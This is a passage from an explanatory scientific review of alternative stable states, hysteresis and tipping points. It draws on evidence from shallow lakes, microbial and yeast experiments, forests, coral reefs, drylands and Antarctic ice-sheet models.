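Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) made the strongest case against the idea that shallow lakes have two alternative stable states. They assembled 2,986 summer averages of phosphorus, nitrogen and chlorophyll from 902 lakes in Denmark and the United States with a mean depth of three metres or less. Weather and fish populations scatter the results of any single year, so they reasoned that averaging over several years should show whether nutrients and algae have one relationship or two.

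The researchers first simulated lakes to learn what each outcome would look like. In one set, every lake followed the same line relating chlorophyll to nutrients. In the other, some lakes followed one line, some followed a steeper and higher one, and some switched between the two. The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples of lakes. In both the simulated and real data, they checked how much of the variation in chlorophyll the nutrients explained, whether the errors of the fitted line formed two clusters, and whether the chlorophyll values themselves did.

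When the simulated lakes had two states, averaging over more years did not improve the fit and made the two clusters more distinct. In the real lakes, by contrast, nutrients explained more of the variation in chlorophyll as the averages lengthened, reaching over 80% with five-year means, and there was only one cluster. Davidson and colleagues concluded that chlorophyll follows nutrients in a predictable way and that the theory of two states does not help explain the data.

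A week later they published an *Author Correction* that replaced a table describing the lakes, in which they had found rounding errors. The average phosphorus concentration across all the lakes, for example, changed from 160 to 157.2 micrograms per litre. The method and conclusion did not change.

Only 99 of the study's 902 lakes had enough data for five-year means. When Davidson and colleagues kept only lakes in the middle range of nutrients, where two states are most likely, 27 lakes remained, and they acknowledged that the larger errors made it harder to draw conclusions. Their main simulation also set the two states far apart, at about 64 and 242 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre for the real lakes' average nitrogen concentration. The checks would have more trouble detecting a smaller difference.

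### Concentration is not inflow

A more basic problem is that the study compared algae with the nutrients in the water, which are a state variable, rather than with the nutrient inflow, which is the control variable in the lake equation. *Regime Shifts in Lakes* treats phosphorus in the water and algae as interchangeable in its version of the model because they rise and fall together.

Two lakes with b = 0.52 and the same inflow of 0.05 can be in alternative stable states, one clear with x = 0.13 and one green with x = 1.31. If algae are proportional to x, both lakes lie on a single straight line in a plot of algae against x, and phosphorus explains all of the difference in algae between them. This perfect fit doesn't rule out alternative stable states, but a plot of algae against inflow would show two lakes with the same inflow and very different amounts of algae.

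Total phosphorus and chlorophyll are also linked because total phosphorus includes the phosphorus inside algae. Schindler noted in 2012 that particles usually hold 70% or more of the nutrients in lake water, and that total phosphorus, total nitrogen and chlorophyll are largely measures of the same thing. Some of the 80% therefore reflects the composition of algae, regardless of how many stable states a lake has.

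The test on concentrations therefore can't rule out hysteresis in response to inflow, and it is weakest for the sediment mechanism. It is much more relevant to ecologists' frequent claim that shallow lakes with the same phosphorus concentration, in the range of roughly 50 to 200 micrograms per litre, can be either clear with plants or green without them. If sheltered zooplankton and firm sediment kept plant-filled lakes clear for many years, those lakes should have had persistently fewer algae than other lakes with the same phosphorus concentration. The five-year means showed no sign of a separate group of such lakes.

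The check for two clusters of chlorophyll values does not depend on concentration, but it could miss alternative stable states. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) explains that a snapshot of many sites would show two clusters only if the sites share similar conditions, the sample includes both states, and each site has had time to settle. The 902 lakes differ widely in depth, size and nutrient supply, so their thresholds would differ too. Even if many of the lakes had two possible states, their chlorophyll values could blur into one broad cluster.

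Andersen and colleagues defend the view that lakes change gradually. They cite shallow Danish lakes in which algae declined gradually as phosphorus fell, and a set of 39 lakes that lost their plants gradually as nutrients rose. This is evidence against sudden jumps, but weaker evidence against hysteresis, because their own layered model of Lake Hinge changes gradually and still has two thresholds.

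Reviews published in 2026 do not settle whether shallow lakes have two alternative states. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, say only that ecologists have "posited" two states, and present evidence of a linear response as well as evidence for feedbacks. Paige and colleagues report that some researchers attribute the observed shifts to transients or outside disturbances, while others point to lakes that recovered along a different path from their decline. Long records of nutrient inflow, covering both its rise and its fall, would provide a more direct test than concentration measurements, however numerous.

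### Removing fish

Biomanipulation is in effect another test of whether a lake has two stable states. Managers remove fish that eat zooplankton, or add predators of those fish. The zooplankton multiply and eat the algae, light reaches the bed, and plants can return. This changes the lake's state while the nutrient inflow stays the same. If the lake has two stable states at that inflow, a single intervention could be enough to keep it clear.

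Biomanipulation by removing fish often works at first, but the effect tends not to last. Van Wijk and colleagues cite 20 turbid Dutch lakes, in 8 of which fish removal cleared the water enough to make the bottom visible. Davidson and colleagues report that where nutrients stayed high, lakes gradually became turbid again over 5 to 10 years. In the 2023 press release *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study*, their co-author Daniel Graeber concludes that biomanipulation cannot stabilise shallow lakes because they have no alternative stable state, and that only a consistent reduction in nutrients will work.

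The theory that lakes have two stable states also predicts relapses after fish removal when the nutrient load is high enough, so the relapses do not disprove it. In the simple model by van Wijk and colleagues, a lake with a load of 3 mg has only a green state, so its plants would disappear again after any fish removal. At 2 mg they would persist. A relapse is evidence against two states only if the load was between the thresholds, and few managers know where those are. Even a relapse at a moderate load does not settle the question. Krueger and colleagues describe lakes that swing regularly between clear and turbid water, because the plants that clear the water also help phosphorus build up in the sediment, which later releases it.

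Everyone in the dispute recommends cutting the nutrient inflow, but they expect different results from a partial cut. If Davidson and colleagues are right, each reduction brings some improvement after a delay, and removing fish is at best a temporary aid. In a lake with two states, a cut that stops short of the recovery threshold may achieve very little by itself. But once the load is below the collapse threshold, removing fish could make the water clear permanently, without the much deeper cut otherwise needed.

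## Reefs, forests, drylands and laboratory communities

Microbiologists can start many copies of a bacterial community from the same state, change only the nutrient supply, and watch several generations within days. Nobody can do this with hundreds of lakes, and for forests and reefs, ecologists mostly have to infer thresholds from maps and incomplete records.

### Gut bacteria

In *Emergence of alternative states in a synthetic human gut microbial community* (2025), Rios Garza, Liu and colleagues grew three common gut bacteria together in vessels of about 10 millilitres. Nutrient liquid flowed in continuously while a pipette removed old liquid. The control variable was the dilution rate, the share of the liquid replaced each hour. At a rate of 0.04 per hour, a species has to double about every 17 hours to avoid being washed out.

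One of the three species, *Blautia hydrogenotrophica*, consumes the sugar trehalose while it is available and leaves the glucose to the others. When trehalose runs out, *Blautia* switches to glucose and competes strongly with *Roseburia intestinalis*. The third species, *Bacteroides thetaiotaomicron*, does well in either case.

This switch creates a positive feedback. If many *Blautia* cells are eating glucose, they quickly use up any extra trehalose that a faster flow brings in, so trehalose stays scarce and *Blautia* keeps eating glucose. If few cells are eating glucose, trehalose builds up and keeps the rest of the population from switching to glucose.

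The researchers grew each species alone, fitted a model to the measurements and used it to predict how the species would behave together. In the model, the community changes sharply between dilution rates of 0.039 and 0.040 per hour. *Blautia* and *Bacteroides* dominate at lower rates, and *Bacteroides* and *Roseburia* at higher ones. If the flow stops and then returns to its old rate, *Blautia* remains abundant. In simulations where the acidity changes, the final state also depends on the community's history, but only if *Blautia* and the other species can switch between ways of feeding.

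The researchers tested the prediction in two experiments, each with 12 vessels fed at a rate of about 0.04. In one, they stopped the feed to six vessels for 12 hours, added fresh liquid and then restored the original feed. These vessels moved to a state with abundant *Blautia* and *Bacteroides* and little *Roseburia*, as predicted, and did not return.

In the other experiment, six vessels received acidic liquid for a day and later had their feed stopped for 12 hours. Once normal conditions returned, some vessels went back to their earlier composition, some settled with all three species present, and others became dominated by *Bacteroides*. A repeat with eight disturbed and six undisturbed vessels produced two of the three outcomes. Vessels given the same treatment can end up in different states if the disturbance leaves them close to a boundary between basins.

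The experiment is strong evidence for alternative stable states, but it does not trace a hysteresis loop. The researchers did not raise the dilution rate to the point where *Roseburia* recovered, so the recovery threshold is unknown. The vessels also ran very close to the predicted switching point, where small differences in flow could matter. However, undisturbed vessels running in parallel settled into a steady state of their own.

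Both 12-vessel experiments started with five species, and the repeat with only three species did not include the treatment that stopped the feed without acid. The researchers also did not add *Roseburia* back to vessels where it had become rare or had disappeared. If it could re-establish itself, its absence would not be a stable state. They did not directly observe the switch in feeding within the mixed community, so the evidence for the mechanism comes from the model and measurements of trehalose.

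### Yeast near extinction

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, had already located a fold in a living population. Baker's yeast breaks down sucrose outside its cells, so each cell benefits from sugar that its neighbours release. Yeast grows about 40% faster at intermediate densities than at low ones.

Each day the researchers moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh liquid. A dilution factor of 750 means they transferred one part in 750, so the yeast had to multiply 750-fold by the next day to keep its numbers steady. They tested many starting densities at each of eight dilution factors.

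| Daily dilution factor | Doublings a day needed to hold steady | Sparse culture | Dense culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8.0 | survives | survives |
| 500 to 1,600 | 9.0 to 10.6 | dies out | survives |
| above 1,600 | more than 10.6 | dies out | dies out |

As the dilution factor rose, the density of the surviving cultures fell and the minimum density needed for survival rose until the two met, forming the fold that the equations predict. After a one-day dose of salt, cultures at low dilution factors recovered, but those at higher ones died out because the same shock pushed them below the minimum density.

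The exact position of the fold is uncertain. In *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, yeast survived at a dilution factor of 1,400 and died out at 1,600, and a fitted model put the fold at about 1,505. Close to the fold, yeast responds slowly and random variation is large, so researchers need more time to tell survival from a slow decline.

A dense yeast culture collapses only when the dilution factor exceeds roughly 1,500, but a sparse, living one recovers only when the factor falls below some value between 250 and 500. Dai and colleagues inferred this hysteresis from cultures that started at different densities, rather than by taking one culture through collapse and back.

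A competing strain can hide an approaching collapse. *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse* (2013) describes a mixture of yeast that breaks down sucrose and a parasitic strain that competes with it. The mixture collapsed at a dilution factor of about 2,000. The sucrose-digesting yeast became more numerous as conditions worsened and was most abundant close to the tipping point.

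Jeff Gore, whose laboratory ran the 2012 experiment, told MIT News that wild populations also change suddenly, but that it is very hard to prove that this mechanism is the cause. Lake Vechten in the Netherlands illustrates the difficulty. *Oxic-anoxic regime shifts mediated by feedbacks between biogeochemical processes and microbial community dynamics* (Bush, Diao and colleagues, 2017) reports that the lake's deep water was rich in oxygen in spring but had none in autumn, at the same strength of mixing. That matches the hysteresis loop in the paper's model of competing microbes, but a single year's record cannot rule out that oxygen was just slow to respond to changes in mixing.

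### Forest and savanna

Fire helps maintain tropical forest and savanna as distinct states. Savanna grass dries out and burns, and the fires kill young trees before they grow tall enough to survive. In a forest, shade limits the growth of grass, so fires have little fuel.

A second feedback works through rainfall. Trees draw water from the soil and release it through their leaves, and some of it falls as rain downwind. Clearing forest can therefore reduce rainfall hundreds of kilometres away, whereas fire mainly affects neighbouring land.

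Rocha and colleagues list a threshold of 1,500 mm of rain a year for a change from forest to savanna and 2,000 mm for a change from savanna to forest. At 1,800 mm a year, land could remain either forest or savanna. If a forest's annual rainfall fell from 1,800 to 1,400 mm, it would become savanna, and it would stay savanna after rainfall returned to 1,800 mm. For the forest to return, rainfall would have to rise by another 200 mm, or people would have to keep fire out long enough for trees to close the canopy.

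Much of the evidence for these thresholds comes from satellite maps. In 2011, teams led by Marina Hirota and Carla Staver analysed tree cover across the tropics. At intermediate rainfall, many places had few trees and many had dense forest, but few had intermediate cover, as they should if tree cover depended smoothly on rainfall. The researchers interpreted the common levels of cover as alternative stable states and the rare levels between them as unstable states. The rainfall at which one of the common levels disappears then gives an estimate of a fold.

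The gap might partly come from the maps. In 2014 Niall Hanan and colleagues pointed out that the software used to estimate tree cover from satellite data sorts pixels into groups, which can leave gaps in the estimates even where the real cover varies smoothly.

Even a real gap might not result from alternative stable states. Two places with the same rainfall can differ in soil, dry-season length or land use, and each may have only one stable state. Staver's team allowed for soil and season, and found that across a wide range of intermediate rainfall only fire distinguished savanna from forest. This fits the feedback, but grass both causes and results from fire, so the pattern alone cannot show which came first. A stronger test would exclude fire from some plots, burn others and follow both for decades.

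### How close is the Amazon?

Estimates for the Amazon combine two control variables, forest clearing and global warming. Rocha and colleagues cite a proposed threshold of 40% deforestation, or 25% as a precautionary figure, and put present losses at 20%.

The more recent estimate comes from Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Tipping Points Report 2025*. According to Science News' *Coral collapse signals Earth's first climate tipping point* (2025), they conclude that 22% deforestation is enough to lower the warming threshold to 1.5 °C. The article puts present deforestation at 17%, which leaves a margin of five percentage points, compared with two by the other count.

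A single threshold for the whole basin is also a simplification. Wind carries moisture from the Atlantic westward across the forest, so clearing in the east can dry land in the west. Hastings and colleagues cite work on a domino effect in which one patch of forest after another degrades as its rain declines. The forest's fate then depends on where people clear it as well as how much.

Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies* describes large-scale degradation and regime shifts in the Amazon at 1.5 to 2 °C of warming, which would turn forested areas into "altered ecosystems". These ecosystems would not necessarily be savanna, and different areas could change at different times. The feedbacks are well understood, but nobody has observed a large part of the Amazon collapse and recover, so the size of its hysteresis loop is still an estimate.

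### Coral reefs and the 1.2 °C threshold

Reef-building corals depend on algae that live inside their tissue and supply much of their food. When the water gets too hot, corals expel the algae and turn white, which is called bleaching. If the heat lasts, the corals die.

Lenton and colleagues estimate that warm-water reefs reach their tipping point between 1 and 1.5 °C of global warming, with a central estimate of 1.2 °C, and conclude that reefs are already crossing it. They consider it more than 99% likely that reefs will tip if warming stabilises at 1.5 °C.

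McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025), in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, explain how the reef specialists reached this view. Warming stood at about 1.35 °C, above the central estimate, and 2024 was above 1.5 °C. The specialists expected long-term warming to reach 1.5 °C within a decade. A global bleaching event from 2023 to 2025 had also exposed more than 80% of reefs to dangerous heat.

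Warming had already passed 1.2 °C when the previous edition appeared in 2023, but that edition did not report that reefs had crossed a tipping point. McField and colleagues say they have since become more certain because of the bleaching and because warming is closer to the upper end of the range. Their claim is therefore an expert judgement about accumulating damage, and no one observed reefs worldwide passing a fold on a particular date.

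McField and colleagues write, "We're not saying everything is now lost," although news reports described a point of no return. They think reefs can remain functional at a meaningful scale only if warming stabilises below 1.2 °C after as small and short an overshoot as possible. *Case Studies* also recommends an eventual return to 1 °C. McField and colleagues believe this is feasible if countries cut methane and other short-lived greenhouse gases and pay for large-scale removal of carbon dioxide. They also call for less overfishing and pollution, which would help reefs survive the heat in the meantime.

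Some scientists dispute the claim that warm-water coral reefs have passed a tipping point. In The Guardian's *Planet's 1st Climate Tipping Point Reached, report says*, the reef ecologist Peter Mumby accepted that reefs were declining but pointed to emerging evidence that corals can adapt, which could keep some reefs viable even at 2 °C of warming. If so, the threshold can move and differs between reefs. Pep Canadell, who directs the Global Carbon Project, took no side on what he called "the controversy over what is and is not a tipping point". He told Science Media Centre Spain, in *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025), that the damage was growing every year regardless.

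### Threshold or hysteresis on reefs

The lower figure, 1 °C, is the bottom of the estimated range for collapse, so 1.2 °C and 1 °C are not separate thresholds for collapse and recovery. To demonstrate hysteresis in response to temperature, researchers would have to find that reefs that thrived at 1 °C during warming stayed degraded after the planet cooled back to 1 °C. The planet has not cooled, so no such evidence exists.

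Repeated heatwaves can produce a threshold without any hysteresis. Suppose coral cover N, as a share of its maximum, regrows at the rate

dN/dt = 0.15 × N × (1 − N)

per year, and each heatwave kills 60% of the coral. Sparse coral multiplies by e^(0.15T) in the T years between heatwaves. Since 40% survives each one, the coral persists only if 0.4 × e^(0.15T) is more than 1, which requires T to be more than 6.1 years.

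| Years between heatwaves | Coral cover just before each heatwave, once settled |
|---|---|
| 20 | 92% |
| 10 | 57% |
| 7 | 19% |
| 5 | none |

The rates are only illustrative, but the pattern is general. Coral cover falls steeply as heatwaves become more frequent, and below a certain interval between them the coral eventually dies out. Because this reef has only one stable state at each interval, cover climbs back to 57% if the interval returns to 10 years while some coral survives.

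Recent monitoring shows that reefs have less time to recover from damage. The Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network's *Marine heatwaves are closing the window for coral reef recovery* (2026) draws on data from 36,886 sites in 124 countries and territories. Hard coral cover has fallen 9.5% from its 1980–2009 average, but it recovered by about 6% between 2017 and 2019, so corals could still regrow when they had a respite. *Coral recovery time cut short by warming oceans* (Lyne, 2026) reports that damaging events now arrive before recovering corals can mature and reproduce.

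*Most of the World's Shallow Coral Reefs Could Collapse* (Tomassoni, 2026) describes an International Union for Conservation of Nature assessment of 127 major reef ecosystems, which found that the vast majority of shallow reefs could stop functioning as habitat by 2075. This danger does not depend on hysteresis, because it exists whether or not later cooling would bring the reefs back.

Some feedbacks on reefs could produce true hysteresis. Once coral dies, seaweed can take over the space and trap sediment, which makes it harder for young corals to settle. Fish and other grazers keep seaweed down, so a reef with too few of them may not recover. Rocha and colleagues add that when many reefs in a region degrade, fewer coral larvae reach each one.

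Hastings and colleagues consider the evidence good that reefs can end up in different states, based on declines at single sites and comparisons between places. But the control variable in most of this work is grazing, which overfishing reduces. Two stable states at the same level of grazing would not show that reefs collapse and recover at different temperatures, although seaweed could delay or prevent recovery after cooling. Reef scientists also call a change a "phase shift" if it lasts at least five years, which is too short to distinguish a second stable state from slow regrowth.

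### Drylands that change in steps

In parts of the Sahel, such as the "tiger bush" of Niger, shrubs grow in stripes separated by bare ground. Plants improve the soil close to them, which helps their neighbours grow, but they also take up water, leaving less for plants further away. This combination of positive feedback at short distances and negative feedback at long distances produces stripes and other regular patterns.

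The ecologist Max Rietkerk, the mathematician Robbin Bastiaansen and their colleagues have argued that such vegetation patterns can let a system avoid one large collapse. When rainfall declines, some plants die, and each remaining plant has more water. The vegetation settles into a sparser pattern and stays there until rainfall declines further. Many different patterns are stable within a certain range of rainfall. Dearing, Thompson and colleagues (2025) write in *Reconciling global tipping point theories* that this theory implies vegetation also recovers in small steps, with only weak hysteresis.

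A gradual change does not by itself mean weak hysteresis, however. Suppose five separate patches each follow the cubic model from earlier, dx/dt = 3x − x³ + m, but some sites are drier than others, so that −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 is added to m in the different patches. As m rises, one patch jumps at each of the values 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and the landscape changes in five steps. As m falls, the patches return at −1, −1.5, −2, −2.5 and −3, so all five are still in the changed state when m is back at 0. The landscape has no single tipping point, but its hysteresis loop is as wide as that of a single patch.

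Hysteresis weakens when neighbouring patches affect each other. Suppose uniform ground is partly in the lower state and partly in the upper state. Seeds, water or fire cross the border, and the state with the deeper valley tends to spread. In the cubic model, the upper state has the deeper valley when m is above 0, and the lower state when m is below 0. If the border can move freely, it reverses direction at 0, so the two thresholds merge.

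This only works once both states are present. A uniform landscape has to reach the fold at m = 2 before it changes, unless a disturbance creates a large enough patch of the other state. On uneven ground the border can also get stuck, which leaves a narrow hysteresis loop. This may be why the transition from forest to savanna can change from abrupt to smooth when models include space. Recovery can also spread from remaining patches, which is a reason to protect them.

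### The magnet analogy

Dearing and colleagues compare ecosystems with magnets, because researchers can switch a magnet back and forth between states in a laboratory as often as they like. The external magnetic field is the control variable, and the magnet's magnetisation is the state variable. A magnet consists of one or more domains, which are regions where the atoms' magnetic directions line up.

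A "hard" magnet with a single domain barely changes until the field is strong enough to flip the whole magnet, and flipping it back takes a strong field in the opposite direction. In a "soft" magnet with many domains, the borders between domains shift in small jumps as the field changes, and the hysteresis loop is usually narrow. Some hysteresis remains because impurities and defects hold the borders in place. Dearing and colleagues suggest that well-mixed lakes resemble hard magnets, while patterned vegetation and other varied landscapes resemble soft ones.

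Some soft magnets switch abruptly. In certain metallic glasses, nearly all the atoms' magnetic moments realign at once when the field reaches a critical value, but the hysteresis loop is narrow, so a small reverse field flips them back. Abruptness and hysteresis are therefore separate properties in magnets, as they are in the definitions of tipping points.

Early reversal also helps in the magnets, where the loop is narrower and shallower if an experimenter reverses the field before all the domains have flipped. Faster changes in the field widen the loop, as in the models with lag. Dearing and colleagues hypothesize that simplifying a landscape, for example by replacing varied vegetation with a single crop, may make its collapse more abrupt and harder to reverse.

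The comparison with magnets explains how one theory can cover both sudden and gradual change, but it cannot show which kind a particular ecosystem will undergo. Unlike a magnet's domains, plants reproduce, die and go extinct. A gradual response does not guarantee a quick recovery either. Dearing and colleagues acknowledge that many restoration projects have been difficult or unexpectedly slow, even though their theory predicts that changes in spatially varied systems are relatively easy to reverse.

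### What the surveys find

Surveys across many ecosystems seldom find thresholds. In 2020 Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues pooled 36 meta-analyses covering more than 4,600 measured effects of environmental change on natural communities. They found that as pressure increased, the responses mostly became larger and more variable, without suddenly accelerating at any point. The freshwater review by Capon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

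These results are evidence against assuming that every ecosystem has a tipping point, but much weaker evidence about any particular ecosystem, because the data could hide real thresholds. Hillebrand's team found that even minor variation in the responses made a threshold undetectable in simulated data. Rocha and colleagues attribute the failure to find thresholds partly to noisy data, and add that many records, like those of the 902 lakes, cover only state variables.

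Averaging data from places with different thresholds also hides the thresholds. Each of the five dryland patches in the example jumps, but their average rises in small steps between m = 1 and m = 3. With a few hundred patches and some measurement error, the average would look like a smooth curve. Many field experiments also compare only one level of added nitrogen or warming with none, and two points cannot reveal a threshold.

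Collections of known cases have the opposite bias. The Regime Shifts Database, which Rocha and colleagues describe, contains more than 3,500 case studies of over 30 types of shift. But it includes only cases for which someone has proposed a clear feedback, so it cannot show how common such shifts are. To estimate how common they are, ecologists would need to choose sites without knowing whether they had shifted, and measure each one at many levels of the control variable, both as that variable rises and as it falls.

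## Climate tipping elements and the ice sheets

The evidence for hysteresis in systems as large as the Greenland ice sheet comes mostly from computer models and traces of past warm periods. Ecologists can compare hundreds of lakes or reefs, but there is only one Greenland ice sheet, and nobody has watched it melt and grow back.

In 2008 Timothy Lenton and colleagues introduced the term "tipping element" for a part of the Earth system, at least subcontinental in size, that may pass a tipping point. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, restate their formal definition of a tipping point as

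|F(ρ ≥ ρc + δρ | T) − F(ρc | T)| ≥ F̂ > 0

where F is the state variable and ρ the control variable. The value ρc is a tipping point if going a tiny amount δρ beyond it changes F by at least F̂ within a time T. Whoever applies the definition has to choose F̂ and T. An ice sheet that takes 5,000 years to melt qualifies if T is 10,000 years but not if T is a century. Nothing in the definition requires the change to be hard to reverse, so a tipping element need not show hysteresis.

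In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues searched the literature for the warming at which each element might tip. The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, the source of the 1.2 °C reef threshold, updates some of their ranges.

| Element | Estimated threshold (°C above pre-industrial) | Can it tip? | Hysteresis as temperature rises and falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.0–1.5 | yes, high confidence | untested |
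| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8–3.4 | yes, high confidence | yes, in models |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1–3 | yes, high confidence | yes, in models |
| East Antarctic basins below sea level | 2–6 | yes, high confidence | yes, in models |
| Rest of East Antarctica | 6–10 | yes, medium confidence | yes, in models |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 1.4–8.0 | yes, medium confidence | yes, in many models |
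| Amazon rainforest, warming alone | 2.0–6.0 | yes, medium confidence for whole regions | plausible, through fire and rainfall |
| Permafrost on land | 1.0–2.4 for local abrupt thaw | only regionally | no single loop |
| Arctic winter sea ice | 4.5–8.7 | uncertain | disputed |
| Arctic summer sea ice | none | no | no |

The confidence ratings express how sure scientists are that an element can tip under plausible conditions over the coming centuries to millennia, not how likely it is to tip. The Atlantic circulation's range means that its threshold could be anywhere between 1.4 and 8 °C, not that the circulation would fail gradually as warming rises through that range. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* puts the likely thresholds of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets near 1.5 °C and that of the Atlantic circulation near 2 °C. Warming is now about 1.4 °C.

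Thawing permafrost can cause a lasting loss of carbon even without a global threshold. Permafrost is ground that stays frozen for at least two years, and its top three metres hold more than 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. As the ice in the ground melts, individual slopes can slump and ponds can form abruptly, but this happens at different temperatures in different places, so total thaw increases fairly smoothly with warming. The lost carbon would still take a very long time to return to the soil, because permafrost forms slowly.

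Scientists now rate Arctic winter sea ice as an uncertain tipping element, partly because Hankel and Tziperman found a fold in a sea-ice model in 2023.

### Three feedbacks that remove ice

The Greenland ice sheet would raise sea level by about 7 metres if it melted completely, and the Antarctic ice sheet by about 58 metres, of which West Antarctica accounts for about 5. Three positive feedbacks can make the loss of ice self-sustaining.

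Marine ice sheet instability affects ice that rests on a bed below sea level, as most of West Antarctica's ice does. Such ice flows outwards until it is thin enough to float, at a boundary called the grounding line. Ice floats when it is thinner than about 1.12 times the depth of the water, so the deeper the bed at the grounding line, the thicker the ice there. In a formula Christian Schoof derived in 2007, the outflow grows with roughly the 4.75th power of the thickness, so it roughly doubles if the grounding line moves from a bed 600 metres deep to one 700 metres deep.

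An ice sheet's grounding line, where the ice begins to float, stays put when the outflow across it equals the snowfall between it and the sheet's central ridge. Suppose a warm ocean pushes the line inland a little, which reduces the snow supply. If the bed rises inland, the ice at the new line is thinner, so the outflow drops steeply and the ice advances again. If the bed deepens inland, the ice at the new line is thicker, so the outflow rises while the supply falls, and the retreat continues until the line reaches a bed that rises inland. Floating ice shelves that press against islands or the sides of a bay can hold back the flow and stabilise a grounding line even on a deepening bed.

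The melt-elevation feedback arises because a melting ice sheet's surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it further. Air warms by about 6.5 °C for each kilometre of descent. Suppose that each degree of warming lowers the surface by 100 metres. One degree of warming then adds another 0.65 °C at the surface, which lowers it by another 65 metres, and so on. These steps shrink and add up to about 2.9 °C of surface warming and 286 metres of lowering. If each degree lowers the surface by more than 154 metres, every step is larger than the one before and the surface does not settle at a new height. As the planet warms, melting spreads over more of the surface, so an ice sheet can pass from the first case to the second.

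The same feedback makes regrowth harder. Once the ice is gone, snow has to survive on bedrock that may be two kilometres lower than the old surface, where the air is 13 °C warmer.

The third feedback, darkening, also operates in sea ice. On an ice sheet, melting snow exposes darker ice and leaves ponds, and retreating ice uncovers rock and ocean. Sellevold and Vizcaíno (2020), in *Global Warming Threshold and Mechanisms for Accelerated Greenland Ice Sheet Surface Mass Loss*, raised carbon dioxide in a climate model by 1% a year to four times its pre-industrial level. At 2.7 °C of global warming, the zone of net melting began to spread faster, and the old snow lost its capacity to soak up and refreeze meltwater. Six years later, Greenland's ice surface as a whole was losing more ice than snowfall added. Before the acceleration, the extra energy for melting came mainly from heat radiated by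 the air. After it, bare ice spread and made the surface much darker.

Other processes counteract the loss. Warmer air brings more snow, and bedrock rises when ice no longer weighs it down, which makes the water at the grounding line shallower.

### Warming Antarctica by one degree in 10,000 years

To separate hysteresis from lag, modellers run quasi-equilibrium experiments, in which they raise the temperature so slowly that the ice almost keeps pace, then lower it at the same rate. In *The hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet*, Garbe, Albrecht and colleagues (2020) changed the global temperature by 0.0001 °C a year, so that 10 °C of warming took 100,000 model years. The planet is currently warming more than 200 times as fast.

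Even at this pace, the lag equation from earlier puts the ice a full degree behind the temperature during both warming and cooling, assuming a response time of 10,000 years. Garbe and colleagues therefore also held the temperature fixed at every degree or half degree and let the model run until the ice stopped changing. At 6 °C of warming, the retreating and regrowing ice sheets differed by more than 35 metres of sea level in the slow runs, but by little more than 20 metres once they had settled, a difference that further waiting would not remove.

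In the equilibrium states, West Antarctica partly collapses at around 2 °C of warming, mainly through the instability at the grounding line. Between 6 and 9 °C, the Antarctic ice sheet loses more than 70% of its volume as the melt-elevation feedback begins in the east. Above 10 °C, almost no ice is left.

During cooling, the West Antarctic grounding lines do not return to their modern positions until the planet is at least 1 °C colder than before industrialisation. The total volume of ice nearly recovers at the pre-industrial temperature, but the ice is in different places, so comparing only the totals would make the loss look reversed. Garbe and colleagues suggest that today's ice sheet may be a legacy of the last ice age, when the planet was 3 to 4 °C colder. If so, present conditions alone would not rebuild the modern West Antarctic ice sheet if it were lost.

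The modelled thresholds for the parts of the ice sheet below sea level depend strongly on the model's settings and grid cell size, but the large loss above 8 °C is much less sensitive to them.

### Many thresholds instead of one

A steady rise in temperature can make a collapse look like a steep but gradual response. If part of an ice sheet takes 5,000 years to disappear after passing a fold, and the temperature rises by another 0.5 °C in that time, the loss appears spread over that 0.5 °C.

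Swierczek-Jereczek, Alvarez-Solas and colleagues (2026), in *Highlighting processes underlying the stability and hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet*, avoided this with an adaptive method. Their program raises the temperature only while the ice sheet is losing less than 40 billion tonnes a year, averaged over the previous 100 years, and otherwise holds it constant until the ice settles. To check the result, they held the temperature fixed at intervals of about 0.1 °C for 30,000 years during the retreat and 50,000 years during the regrowth. The adaptive run differed from these settled states by only about a metre of sea level on average. In Garbe and colleagues' experiment, the slow run and the settled state differed by up to 22 metres during regrowth.

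The retreat included 12 self-sustained collapses, each equivalent to more than half a metre of sea-level rise. One was in West Antarctica, two were in the eastern interior, and nine were in the East Antarctic basins below sea level, to which Armstrong McKay and colleagues had assigned a single threshold. West Antarctica and the Wilkes basin, the first large eastern basin to go, added almost nothing to sea level before they collapsed, so a small contribution so far doesn't show that an ice sheet is safe.

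| Region | Warming at which it collapses | Warming at which it regrows |
|---|---|---|
| West Antarctica | just below 2.3 °C | only partly regrown at 0 °C |
| Wilkes basin | 5.9 °C | below 1 °C |
| Aurora basin | 8.6 °C | 2.6 °C |

Basins do not simply recover in the reverse order of their collapse. Aurora is the last major basin to lose its ice and also one of the last to regain it. Many islands hold its grounding line in place during the retreat, while its width and ragged coastline hinder the ice from advancing again.

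Regrowth also depends on a process that the researchers call the perimeter feedback. Ice melts and flows away fastest at its edges. When two ice caps touch, part of their edges becomes interior, so the combined cap loses less ice and thickens. This widens the join and removes more edge. Ice advancing across a bay also loses less when its new front is shorter than the ragged coastline it replaces. In the model, East Antarctic ice reaches most of the coast at about 4 °C of warming but cannot cross the basins until the ocean cools further.

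Swierczek-Jereczek and colleagues found a hysteresis loop up to 4.5 °C wide, compared with 2.5 °C in the equilibrium states of Garbe and colleagues. Swierczek-Jereczek and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the ocean. In their model, seawater melts ice slightly inland of the grounding line, as satellites have observed, and fast-flowing ice slides more easily. A version with stronger ocean warming gave an even wider loop. The reliability of the estimated width therefore depends on how well the model represents the narrow zone near the grounding line, which few instruments can reach.

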